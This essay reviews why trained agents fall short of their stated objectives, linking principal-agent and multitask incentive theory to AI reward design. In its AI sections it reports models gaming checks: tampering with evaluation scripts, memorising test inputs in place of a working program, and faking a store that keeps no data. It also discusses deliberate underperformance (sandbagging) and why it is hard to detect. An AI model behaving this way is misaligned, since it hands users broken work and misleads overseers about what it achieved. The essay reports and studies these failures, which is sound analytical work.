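# Specification gaps: why learned agents fall short of their stated objectives when effort and performance are poorly observed

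## What a specification gap is and how effort can be hidden in a learned agent

A specification gap is the difference between the objective stated for a learned agent and what the agent does after training. A learned agent is a computer program that takes actions towards a goal and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most current examples are large language models that read files, write code and run commands with little supervision. Developers train these systems on whatever they can score, and the score rarely covers everything the instructions require. Economists have spent decades studying a similar problem, in which people delegate work to others whose diligence nobody can observe.

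Suppose a small firm has a program that reads invoices and exports them to an accounts file, but crashes on any invoice dated 29 February. The firm asks a coding agent to make the program handle every valid date. The agent can read a handful of visible tests and run them as often as it likes. These tests check that the program correctly reads the dates on invoices from 2020 and 2024. The agent returns a patch (a set of changes to the code) that passes every test, but the program still crashes when it exports an invoice dated 29 February.

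### Three places where a gap can open

The intended objective is what the firm wants, and the stated objective is what it wrote down. The two can differ, for example, if the firm also wants its old records left alone but never thought to write that down. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this the requirement gap and includes a case where the omission was basic. An agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name. Its version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test without storing the values at all. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. The requirements did not include the rule that a store must keep what its clients give it, and the researchers admit that they had not thought to state it.

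A gap can also open between the stated objective and the measure (or proxy), which is the quantity that an evaluator scores in place of the objective. In the invoice case, the measure is the share of visible tests that pass. The stated objective, "every valid date", includes the export, which the tests do not cover. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) presents 30 programming tasks designed to measure this kind of gap. Each task has a written specification, a visible suite that tests features one at a time, and a held-out suite that the agent never sees and that combines the same features. For a SQL database, the visible tests try SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, and a held-out test can put all three into one query. The held-out suite adds no requirements, so a sound implementation should pass both. The difference between the two pass rates, Δ = s_val − s_test, measures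 the shortfall. Every frontier agent came close to a full score on the visible suite, but the shortfall persisted. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a hash table of memorised test inputs.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, screens its training tasks for both problems. A language-model judge checks whether each instruction expresses the intended task and whether the tests match the instruction. Against human labels, the judge's best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 95 out of 100 for unclear instructions and 81 for mismatched tests, so bad tests are evidently harder to detect, even when the judge can run the code.

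Finally, the agent's behaviour can fall short on the measure itself, because training favours behaviour that scores well but does not guarantee the best-scoring behaviour. When the Qwen Team reviewed one model's attempts at its training tasks, about 60% passed the tests, compared with 41% of the attempts in which the model tampered with the evaluation scripts (8% of the total). The tampering may not have caused the lower pass rate, since a model might tamper mostly when a task is already going badly. Still, more than half of the attempts with tampering failed the tests, so they met neither the objective nor the measure.

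Strictly defined, a specification gap is the difference between an agent's stated objective and its behaviour, so it does not include anything the firm left out of its instruction. The distinction will matter little to the firm if its records turn out wrong.

### How training turns a score into behaviour

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed.

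A language model's reward usually comes from either human ratings or an automatic verifier. With human ratings, people judge the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and the agent trains against the predictions. An automatic verifier is a program that checks the result, such as a test suite. The Qwen Team builds verifiers from real repairs on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its pipeline splits each accepted repair into the fix and the accompanying tests, restores the broken version of the program, and keeps the tests only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the fixed one. The agent's reward then depends only on whether its own repair passes those tests.

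Agents can exploit both sources. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the human raters. The paper uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and its authors had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course and went round in circles hitting the same ones. Krakovna and her co-authors blamed the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, and warned that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a worse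 one would have missed. Six years later Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, added 26 cases, some from modern language models. These collections show that the behaviour occurs in many kinds of system, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people tend to record the cases that surprise them.

The pattern is older than machine learning. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, describes an insurer that wanted surgical claims paid accurately but counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained and overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so staff soon adopted an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr's list of causes includes managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and their overemphasis on highly visible behaviour. As a result, effort shifts towards what evaluators measure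 and away from what they value but don't measure. This shift is called distortion, and economists later formalised it in the multitask model. Goodhart's law is a statistical version of this point. Its original wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

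### Principal, agent and hidden action

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sets out two conditions that make this relation difficult. The principal cannot directly observe the agent's action, and the action affects the outcome without fully determining it. The second condition matters because otherwise the principal could infer the action from the outcome. For example, a patient who recovers slowly cannot tell whether the doctor was careless or the illness was hard to treat.

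Arrow calls this situation hidden action, and insurers call it moral hazard. The typical hidden action is effort, which is a burden to the agent but raises the probability of exceeding any given level of success. Arrow distinguishes this from hidden information, where the principal may see the action but lacks the knowledge to judge it. A coding agent presents both problems, because it has read code that the firm has not read, and the firm does not see how carefully it read.

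Developers keep records of every command an agent runs, but the agent's effort is still hidden from whoever or whatever assigns the score. A reward based on tests depends only on the final state of the code, so a repair that followed an hour of checking and a repair that followed none receive the same reward if both pass. The log of a long job is also of limited use to the customer because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, agents now write more code than any developer can review.

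*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) applies the economic model almost directly. Its agent chooses between a cheap language model and an expensive one and decides how many tokens (small units of text) to spend on reasoning. The principal sees only the quality of the output and pays the agent a fixed share of its value. An agent that bears the full price of each extra token but keeps only part of the value it adds has reason to stop early. This describes a company reselling a model's work fairly well, but a trained network doesn't pay for its tokens, so its cost of effort must have another source.

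### What effort means for a model, and what makes it costly

For a model, effort is work that raises quality but uses more resources, such as generating reasoning tokens, reading files, running checks, and calling tools. Several developers now offer it as a setting. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes the setting as a tradeoff between thoroughness and token use. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, also from Anthropic, adds that the level governs how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. In the invoice case, a low setting might mean that the agent never opens the export module.

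*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) observes that when models are rewarded only for correct results, a correct answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000, and models drift towards using thousands. Developers therefore add a length penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of tokens.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports the effect of a blunt length penalty on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token, so a correct answer of 200 tokens earned nothing. After 50 training steps, the average answer to a set of school mathematics problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. These figures imply that the average reward still rose, from about 0.15 (0.539 minus 0.392) to 0.21 (0.356 minus 0.147), leaving aside a further term that keeps the model near its starting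 point. The length penalty plays the same role as Arrow's "disutility" in the economic model, but it involves no felt reluctance to work.

Commercial versions are gentler. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its own in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Each training prompt carries a requested effort level b between 1 and 100, and the deduction is

min{C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm}, with k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b_min)/τ).

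Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm is a reference length, and C_max is a cap on the deduction. The deduction per token, k(b), falls exponentially as the requested effort b rises, and τ sets how fast. The training procedure compares answers only with others at the same effort level, so it never compares a terse low-effort answer with a long high-effort one. Customers get three effort settings: low (b = 50), high (75) and max (100).

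Hard limits also make tokens scarce. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context limit, and developers cap how much it may generate and truncate anything longer. Customers have compute budgets too, with each token counting against a usage allowance or a bill. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) shows that weakening the length penalty leads to more truncation. Without a penalty, the model's accuracy on the study's paired test questions rose to 61.7%, but about a third of its reasoning traces hit the 4,096-token ceiling unfinished. When the penalty applied only beyond 3,072 tokens, about a tenth hit the ceiling. A 512-token budget roughly halved the reasoning and lowered accuracy to 52.9%. For the smallest model, a 2,048-token budget raised accuracy by 2.5 points on questions that had previously needed little reasoning and lowered it by 5.9 points on those that had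 needed the most. A customer who chooses a cheaper setting may therefore see no change on easy jobs.

Agents can also put in too much effort or misdirect it. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked coding agents step by step and found that, in the study's core settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in successful runs came after the agent had a correct patch. In some runs, the agent went on to break the patch. Higher effort settings lead to more checking, but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that the checking does not reliably improve the result.

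### Five explanations for the same failure

The firm with the invoice program knows that the tests pass and the export crashes. At least five different histories fit those facts.

- **Inability.** The agent looked for the link between the date code and the export and could not work it out.
- **Too little effort.** It could have found the link but never opened the export file.
- **Reward hacking.** It scored well by means that do not serve the objective, for instance by writing special cases for the dates in the tests.
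- **A wrongly learned goal.** It learned to repair only the file named in the error message, because in training that had always been enough.
- **Deliberate underperformance**, or sandbagging. It found the fault in the export and left it there.

Low effort and inability call for different remedies, so it matters which one caused a failure. Raising the effort setting to see whether the failure goes away is an obvious first test, but the result can mislead. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 on a task at each of five effort levels and failed the same two operations every time, which suggested inability. The researchers then found two defects in their own checking program, and after they fixed them, all five levels scored 31. Low effort can also be mistaken for inability. The company FutureSearch found that Claude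 Opus 4.6 on its low setting effectively ignored the standing instructions in its tests, and an observer could easily conclude that the model was unable to follow them.

Reward hacking is easier to trace, at least for those who have the log. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, sorts suspicious runs into categories. It counts obtaining hidden test content and writing narrow special-case fixes as hacking, but not failures of capability, time or format. If the agent's final message claims that the tests pass but no passing run is on record, the report notes the claim, but this alone does not determine whether the run counts as hacking. Krentsel and colleagues stress that reward hacking does not require an intention to cheat. Researchers draw the boundary in different places. Krentsel and colleagues exclude cases where the tests merely fail to enforce the stated requirements,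 while Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking. The smaller models in Zhao and colleagues' study show larger differences, but we would also expect this if those models simply could not make the features work together.

Sandbagging is the hardest to establish. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a test from clinical neuropsychology. A person who knows nothing scores about 25% on questions with four options, and scoring well below that requires recognising the right answers in order to avoid them. But when the small models in the study were told to underperform, they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the test would miss them. A program repair has no fixed list of options, so there is no chance score to compare with. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that even in a real audit,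 it would be hard to tell deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to elicit what a model can do.

Economic models and theorems can show what follows from stated assumptions about rewards and observers. Training experiments let researchers change the reward, the evaluator or the penalty on effort and see how behaviour changes, but often in settings much simpler than a working codebase. Observing deployed systems is more realistic, but it seldom isolates one cause from the other four.

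## Economic theory: hidden effort and incomplete measures of work

Arrow's patient cannot judge the doctor's care from the result, but could still agree to pay more for a quick recovery, which would give the doctor a reason to take care. The doctor's income would then depend partly on luck. Economists have worked out how strongly pay should depend on the result in cases like this, and what happens when the result reflects only part of the work. Their models describe people, who tire and dislike risk, so how far they apply to a trained network has to be considered separately.

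### Paying for a result that depends partly on luck

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, models hidden action mathematically. The agent chooses a level of effort, a, which together with chance produces an outcome x, and the principal promises a payment w(x) that depends only on x. If the principal could see the effort, the two could agree on the right level, with a steady wage for meeting it and a penalty for falling short. Hidden effort would also do no harm if the agent were indifferent to risk, because the agent could keep the whole outcome and pay the principal a fixed fee. The problem arises when effort is hidden and the agent dislikes risk. Pay that varies with x gives the agent a reason to work, but it also exposes the agent to luck, and the agent wants compensation for that risk.

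For a principal who is indifferent to risk, the best contract satisfies

1/U′(w(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a)/f(x, a).

Here U is the agent's utility from money, and U′ is the extra utility from a little more of it. The function f(x, a) is the probability density of outcome x when effort is a, and f_a is the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ, which Holmstrom proves is positive, sets the strength of the incentive. The ratio f_a/f is positive for outcomes that more effort would make more likely, so the agent earns more than the steady wage after them. It is negative for outcomes that more effort would make less likely, and the agent then earns less than the steady wage.

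Within the model, the principal can work out in advance what a rational agent will do under the contract, so the ratio is not strictly evidence about whether the agent slacked. Holmstrom reads it that way, while admitting that this is not quite accurate. A low payment after a bad outcome punishes an agent whom the principal knows to have worked as expected. The principal still has to pay this way, because otherwise the agent would have had no reason to work.

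Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could see the effort, the repairman would receive a flat 1/4 and supply an effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time x, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)². The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it runs for the average time, and much more if it runs for a very long time. Effort falls to 1/2, and the two parties' combined welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

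Now suppose that both parties also see some further signal y, such as a supervisor's impression. Holmstrom's main theorem is that y can make both of them better off if and only if it is informative about effort. A signal is uninformative when the joint density splits into two factors,

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

so that effort appears only alongside x. In that case the outcome already contains everything that y could reveal about effort, and tying pay to y would only add a lottery. In any other case, y is worth using. If the machine can also fail because of a part that the repairman does not control, knowing which part failed lets the owner pay him more when it was not his. The owner can then obtain the same effort at a lower cost.

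Even a very noisy signal, such as a supervisor's passing impression, is worth using to set a risk-averse agent's pay. The owner can attach a very small bonus to it. As the bonus shrinks, the extra pay the agent needs for bearing the added risk falls much faster than the incentive does. Checking only after bad outcomes, or at random, also produces an informative signal and may be cheaper than checking all the time.

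Holmstrom gives several limits to the theorem. It shows that a free informative signal has some value, but not how much, and the value can be negligible. If the parties use only simple contracts, such as pay that rises linearly with the result, an informative signal may not help at all. A further restriction matters more for specification gaps. The repairman has only one kind of effort to give, so anything that gets him to work harder gets him to do more of what the owner wants.

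### A worked bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use a version of the model with straight-line pay, which leads to a formula simple enough to work by hand. Let output be x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance s. The agent receives a fixed sum F plus a share α of output. Effort costs the agent c·e²/2, so each further unit is more burdensome than the last, and r measures the agent's aversion to risk. The contract is then worth as much to the agent as a guaranteed payment of

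F + αe − c·e²/2 − r·α²·s/2.

The last term is the risk premium, the amount the agent would give up to avoid the uncertainty. The agent chooses the effort at which one more unit earns them as much as it costs, so α = c·e and e = α/c. The ideal effort is 1/c, where the cost of one more unit of effort equals the full value of the output it produces, not just the agent's share.

The fixed sum F only moves money from one party to the other. The best share is therefore the one that maximises their joint surplus, which is output minus the cost of effort minus the risk premium:

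e − c·e²/2 − r·α²·s/2 = α/c − α²/(2c) − r·α²·s/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives 1/c − α/c − r·α·s = 0, and so

α = 1/(1 + r·c·s).

With r = 2, c = 1 and s = 0.5, the product r·c·s is 1 and the best share is one half. The ideal effort is 1, so the agent supplies half of it. The alternatives are worse:

| Agent's share α | Effort | Output minus cost of effort | Risk premium | Joint surplus |
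|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A full share induces the ideal effort, but the agent then demands so much compensation for risk that nothing remains for the principal. The best contract yields 0.25, half of the 0.5 that would be possible if the principal could observe effort directly. Under this contract, the agent's effort falls short of the ideal even though neither party has made a mistake, and raising the bonus to close the gap would leave the principal worse off.

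Holmstrom and Milgrom had justified the straight-line contract in 1987 by showing that it is optimal if the agent adjusts effort continuously and watches the results build up. They consider it best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

Evidence for the formula itself is weaker. It implies that bonuses should be smaller where results are noisier. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) surveys studies of the pay of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees, which do not reliably find this pattern and sometimes find the opposite. The formula also implies that every employee should receive at least a small bonus for measured output, because 1/(1 + r·c·s) is greater than zero however large r, c and s are, yet many employees receive a fixed wage.

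### When tasks compete for effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain why employers pay fixed wages. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and that a bonus for one affects how the agent divides attention among all of them. For example, a piece rate in a factory may lead workers to produce more items of lower quality, or to neglect the machines they share.

Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Suppose that teachers divide their effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The best bonus on basic skills is

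α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively. Like c in the simpler formula, C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much harder one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. If C₁₂ is zero and B₁ is 1, the expression reduces to 1/(1 + r·c·s).

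The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured teaching that one more unit of measured teaching displaces, so the numerator is the value of the measured work minus the value of what it displaces. Ignoring risk, if both kinds of teaching are worth 1 per unit, the best bonus is 0.5 when a unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking skills, and 0.1 when it displaces 0.9 of a unit. If it displaces something worth more than itself, the best bonus is negative, even though basic skills are valuable and the test may measure them perfectly. When C₁₂ is negative, work on basic skills makes the other teaching easier, so the bonus should be higher than it would be if the tasks were unrelated.

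Holmstrom and Milgrom then consider an extreme case of competition between tasks, using the example of a contractor working on someone's home. The contractor can spend time on finishing punctually, which the homeowner can measure, or on courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which the homeowner cannot. The contractor finds an hour of either equally burdensome and is content to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee. The job is worth nothing without any attention to detail. Under these assumptions, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality.

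With no bonus, the contractor works the agreeable number of hours and has no preference about how to divide them, so can follow the homeowner's wishes. With even a small bonus for finishing sooner, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. With a penalty for punctuality, the contractor neglects it completely and also works fewer hours. The proof does not depend on noise or risk aversion, so measuring completion time more accurately would not solve the problem with the bonus.

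The result is better taken as a limiting case, since real contractors do not abandon all care for a tiny bonus. Its least obvious assumption is that someone on a flat fee will do a reasonable amount of unmeasured work when asked. Holmstrom and Milgrom state this explicitly because earlier models usually assumed that nobody works without incentive pay. If an agent would do nothing without a bonus, there is no unmeasured work for a strong bonus to displace, and the case for weak rewards mostly disappears.

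A flat wage may not remove the incentive to focus on what is measured. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers without a bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores can bring later pay rises or affect which classes they are given. In their model, the bonus has to account for these indirect rewards.

Weak rewards are only one of the remedies that follow from the model. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with unmeasured work, or divide the tasks differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers should give the easily measured tasks to one of them and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, with strong incentives only for the first. The worker with the measured tasks then has nothing unmeasured to neglect. (Holmstrom's 1982 paper on teams deals with the different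 problem of several agents who share one output.)

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite observational evidence. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. This fits the theory, since franchisees also own the long-term value of the restaurant and would lose by running it down. It would also fit other theories, and no one directly observes C₁₂, on which the prediction depends.

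### The angle between the measure and the objective

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why a bonus can do harm, but a principal choosing between two imperfect measures needs to know how imperfect each one is. George Baker supplied a way to calculate this. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an earlier version of his 1992 model, in which an imperfect proxy leads the agent to put effort into the wrong circumstances, which the principal cannot tell apart from the right ones. This is mathematically the same as putting effort into the wrong tasks. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) then characterises any measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

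Distortion is the angle between two vectors, v, which lists the value of each task to the principal, and m, which lists the effect of each task on the performance measure. If the agent's efforts are a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the principal gains v·a, the sum of each effort multiplied by its value, and the measure equals m·a plus noise. Each task has a separate cost of aᵢ²/2. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows how the angle between v and m determines the surplus, first for an agent who is indifferent to risk.

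1. The principal pays a bonus of α per unit of the measure. The agent does each task until its cost matches its reward, so a = αm. Raising the bonus increases all the efforts in proportion but never changes their mix.
2. The joint surplus is α(v·m) − α²|m|²/2, where |m| is the length of m. It is largest at α = (v·m)/|m|², where it equals (v·m)²/(2|m|²).
3. With no measurement problem, the best efforts would be a = v, with a surplus of |v|²/2.
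4. Dividing the attained surplus by the ideal one gives (v·m)²/(|v|²|m|²), which is the squared cosine of the angle θ between v and m.

Geometrically, the measure determines the direction of the agent's effort, and the bonus determines only how far it goes in that direction. The principal's best choice is the bonus that brings effort to the point on that line closest to the ideal.

Suppose two tasks are equally valuable but only one affects the measure, so that v = (1, 1) and m = (1, 0). The angle between v and m is 45 degrees, and its squared cosine is one half. One unit of effort on each task would produce a value of 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. The best bonus is 1, which leads the agent to put one unit of effort into the measured task and none into the other, producing a value of 1 at a cost of 1/2, for a surplus of 1/2. In the invoice case, this corresponds to an agent that is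 paid only for reading dates when exporting them matters just as much. More generally, if a measure gives equal weight to k out of n equally valuable tasks and ignores the rest, the principal attains k/n of the ideal surplus.

A measure can also be distorted because it counts something worthless. Suppose that only real teaching has value but that drilling pupils in exam technique raises their scores just as much, so that v = (1, 0) and m = (1, 1). The angle is again 45 degrees and the principal again attains half the ideal surplus. But the best bonus is now 0.5, compared with 1 in the example with the missing task, because half of what the principal pays for is drill. The best bonus can therefore differ between two measures that are equally distorted.

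Noise adds a second factor. For a risk-averse agent, the share of the ideal surplus becomes

cos²θ · 1/(1 + r·s/|m|²).

Suppose that r = 2 and s = 0.5, as before, and that only one of two equally valuable tasks is measured. Each factor is then one half, so the principal attains a quarter of the ideal. Averaging many observations would reduce s and bring the second factor close to 1, but it would not change the angle, so collecting more of the same data cannot get the principal more than half of the ideal.

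Baker's framework also addresses why schools give standardised tests but often don't pay teachers by the results, a question Holmstrom's theorem leaves open. Test scores contain information about teaching, so by the theorem they should be worth using to set pay. Baker's answer, as Kaarbøe and Olsen recount it, is that paying for scores would give teachers a reason to raise them in ways that do nothing for the school's real objective. An informative measure can therefore become much less informative once it determines pay.

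Baker's model differs from Holmstrom and Milgrom's on what happens to unmeasured work. In Baker's model, tasks have separate costs, so a bonus for one doesn't reduce effort on another. The unmeasured task gets no effort because nobody pays for it, and it would get none without the bonus either. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example, the bonus leads the contractor to drop work they would otherwise have done. Both models predict that effort will follow the measure, but only the model in which tasks compete for effort predicts that unmeasured work will fall below its earlier level.

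Budde shows that the plain angle between what is valued and what is scored is inaccurate when tasks interact. In his example, only one of two tasks is valuable and the measure counts both equally, so the plain angle gives a share of one half. But each task makes the other easier, so even the ideal plan includes some of the worthless task, and the true share is three quarters. The correct angle is between the efforts the principal would ideally want and the efforts the measure brings about. To judge a measure, the principal therefore needs to know how the tasks interact, as well as what is valued and what is scored.

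### Two experiments with teachers

Teachers are a standard example in this literature, and two research teams have tested incentives on them in randomised trials. One scheme paid teachers for attending school and the other for their pupils' exam results.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) studied teacher absence in rural India. An earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring Works*, describes the design. The researchers randomly chose 57 of 113 schools, where photographs with time and date stamps recorded whether the teacher was present each day, and the teacher's salary depended on attendance. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in these schools and 42% of the time in the comparison schools, so pupils in the schools with cameras had about a third more teaching days.

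A photograph measures attendance with very little noise, so a strong incentive is optimal in the single-task model, and Duflo and colleagues found a strong response. The trial introduced the cameras and the pay scheme together, so a simple comparison of schools cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being paid. To separate them, the researchers estimated a model of the teachers' daily decisions and concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money. The conclusion about money depends on their model, but the finding that absence fell does not.

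The risk is that teachers turn up for the photograph and then do little teaching. But pupils' test scores, which did not affect teachers' pay, rose by 0.17 standard deviations. This is evidence against the extreme outcome in the contractor example, where the unrewarded part of the job collapses. Teachers may still have put somewhat less effort into each hour, if the extra days more than made up for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula suggests why the scheme could work. A teacher who has already given up the day to be at school has less to lose by teaching, so attendance and teaching are more likely to support each other than to compete.

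Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, tested the kind of scheme that Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, their 2008 review of the trial, describes 100 schools in rural Kenya, with 50 randomly chosen to take part and 50 serving as controls. The programme rewarded primary school teachers based on their pupils' exam scores. Teachers could have gamed the scheme by letting weak pupils drop out before the exam, so the designers gave low scores to any pupil who did not sit it.

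Scores rose on the exams that determined the rewards but not on other, unrelated exams. Most of the gain was in the formula used to reward the teachers, and Glewwe and colleagues found that pupils did not keep it after the programme ended. The rule about missing pupils led more of the enrolled pupils to take the exam, which helped the teachers' results, but the dropout rate was the same as in the control schools.

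Programme schools also became more likely to hold exam preparation sessions outside normal hours, by 4.2 percentage points in the first year and 7.4 in the second, according to J-PAL, a research centre that runs and summarises trials of anti-poverty programmes. J-PAL attributes the gains in test scores partly to cramming and to techniques for multiple-choice questions. In its cost comparison, each $100 spent in the second year raised scores on the rewarded tests by 6.29 standard deviations (a figure that must add up small gains over many pupils), but the effect on long-run scores was zero.

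Teachers in Kenya directed their extra effort towards what the bonus formula rewarded, which is the distortion Baker's angle describes. There is much less evidence that the bonus reduced their other work. Teachers in the programme were absent as often as before and set as much homework, and they held the additional sessions outside school hours rather than in place of lessons. The trial could have missed a small fall in other work. Still, the results fit Baker's picture of separate tasks better than that of the contractor who drops everything unmeasured. Pupils in the programme schools seem to have missed out on an improvement, but there is no clear evidence that they lost teaching they would otherwise have had.

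The two trials took place in different countries with different pay schemes, so the contrast between them is at most suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the measure that seems closest to the objective is the better one to reward. Teachers can raise exam scores in ways that teach pupils little, even though an exam score seems much closer to learning than a photograph of a teacher does. The only practical way for a teacher to be photographed at school every day is to go there, and teachers have to be there to do most of what a school wants from them.

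## Theory applied to AI: where the employment model fits a trained system and where it fails

A developer writing a reward function has much the same problem as a school drafting a bonus scheme. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this comparison in detail, and later writers have formalized it in theorems. The comparison holds up well in some respects, but a trained network does not take a job or receive a wage, and has no concern about losing them.

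### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Economists call a contract complete if it is enforceable and fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and hardly anyone can write such a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise is incomplete, although it looks complete, because it has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

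Contracts and rewards have gaps for similar reasons. Nobody can think of every contingency, and covering one more may not be worth the effort. Contracts leave out matters that no court could verify, just as rewards leave out qualities that engineers don't know how to score. Some gaps are deliberate because the parties expect to revise the terms once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating each fault as a mistake. They apply the multitask model to a self-driving car, which a designer can easily reward for arriving quickly but can hardly reward for accommodating other drivers, so it may be better to weaken the reward for speed.

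Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example shows that rewards lack the implied terms that law and custom add to employment contracts. A robot earns reward for each box it carries across a room, and it learned the job in a room without obstacles. When a vase is later placed on its usual path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, expecting otherwise to pay for the breakage, lose the job, or at least feel ashamed. A fixed rule against breaking things would not be an adequate substitute, because nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that AI systems will need some way to learn and apply a community's norms, whatever those are.

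A current language model has processed a great deal of text about breakages before anyone trains it on a task, so unlike that robot, it may well go around the vase without a reward for doing so. It is a separate question how much of this tendency would survive training that rewards only moving the boxes.

### An agent with no interests of its own

Employees want things for themselves, such as money and rest. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that AI differs in this respect, and that its misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry between the principal and the agent". If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. Here the agent does not know what the principal wants, whereas in Arrow's account the principal does not know what the agent did.

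"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows a number θ that determines it. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

The robot can fall short even though its only aim is the human's reward. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, since these are worth slightly more. If the robot expects this and began by treating every θ as equally likely, it can infer only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human could have prompted the better choice by making one of each, which is worth only 0.04 less than two paperclips,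 provided that the robot understood the hint.

Such an agent needs no compensation for risk and has no reason to shirk, so much of the contract theory is unnecessary for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see giving a robot the true human utility function as equivalent to Holmstrom's fixed-fee arrangement, in which the agent keeps the whole outcome. However, nobody can write that function down.

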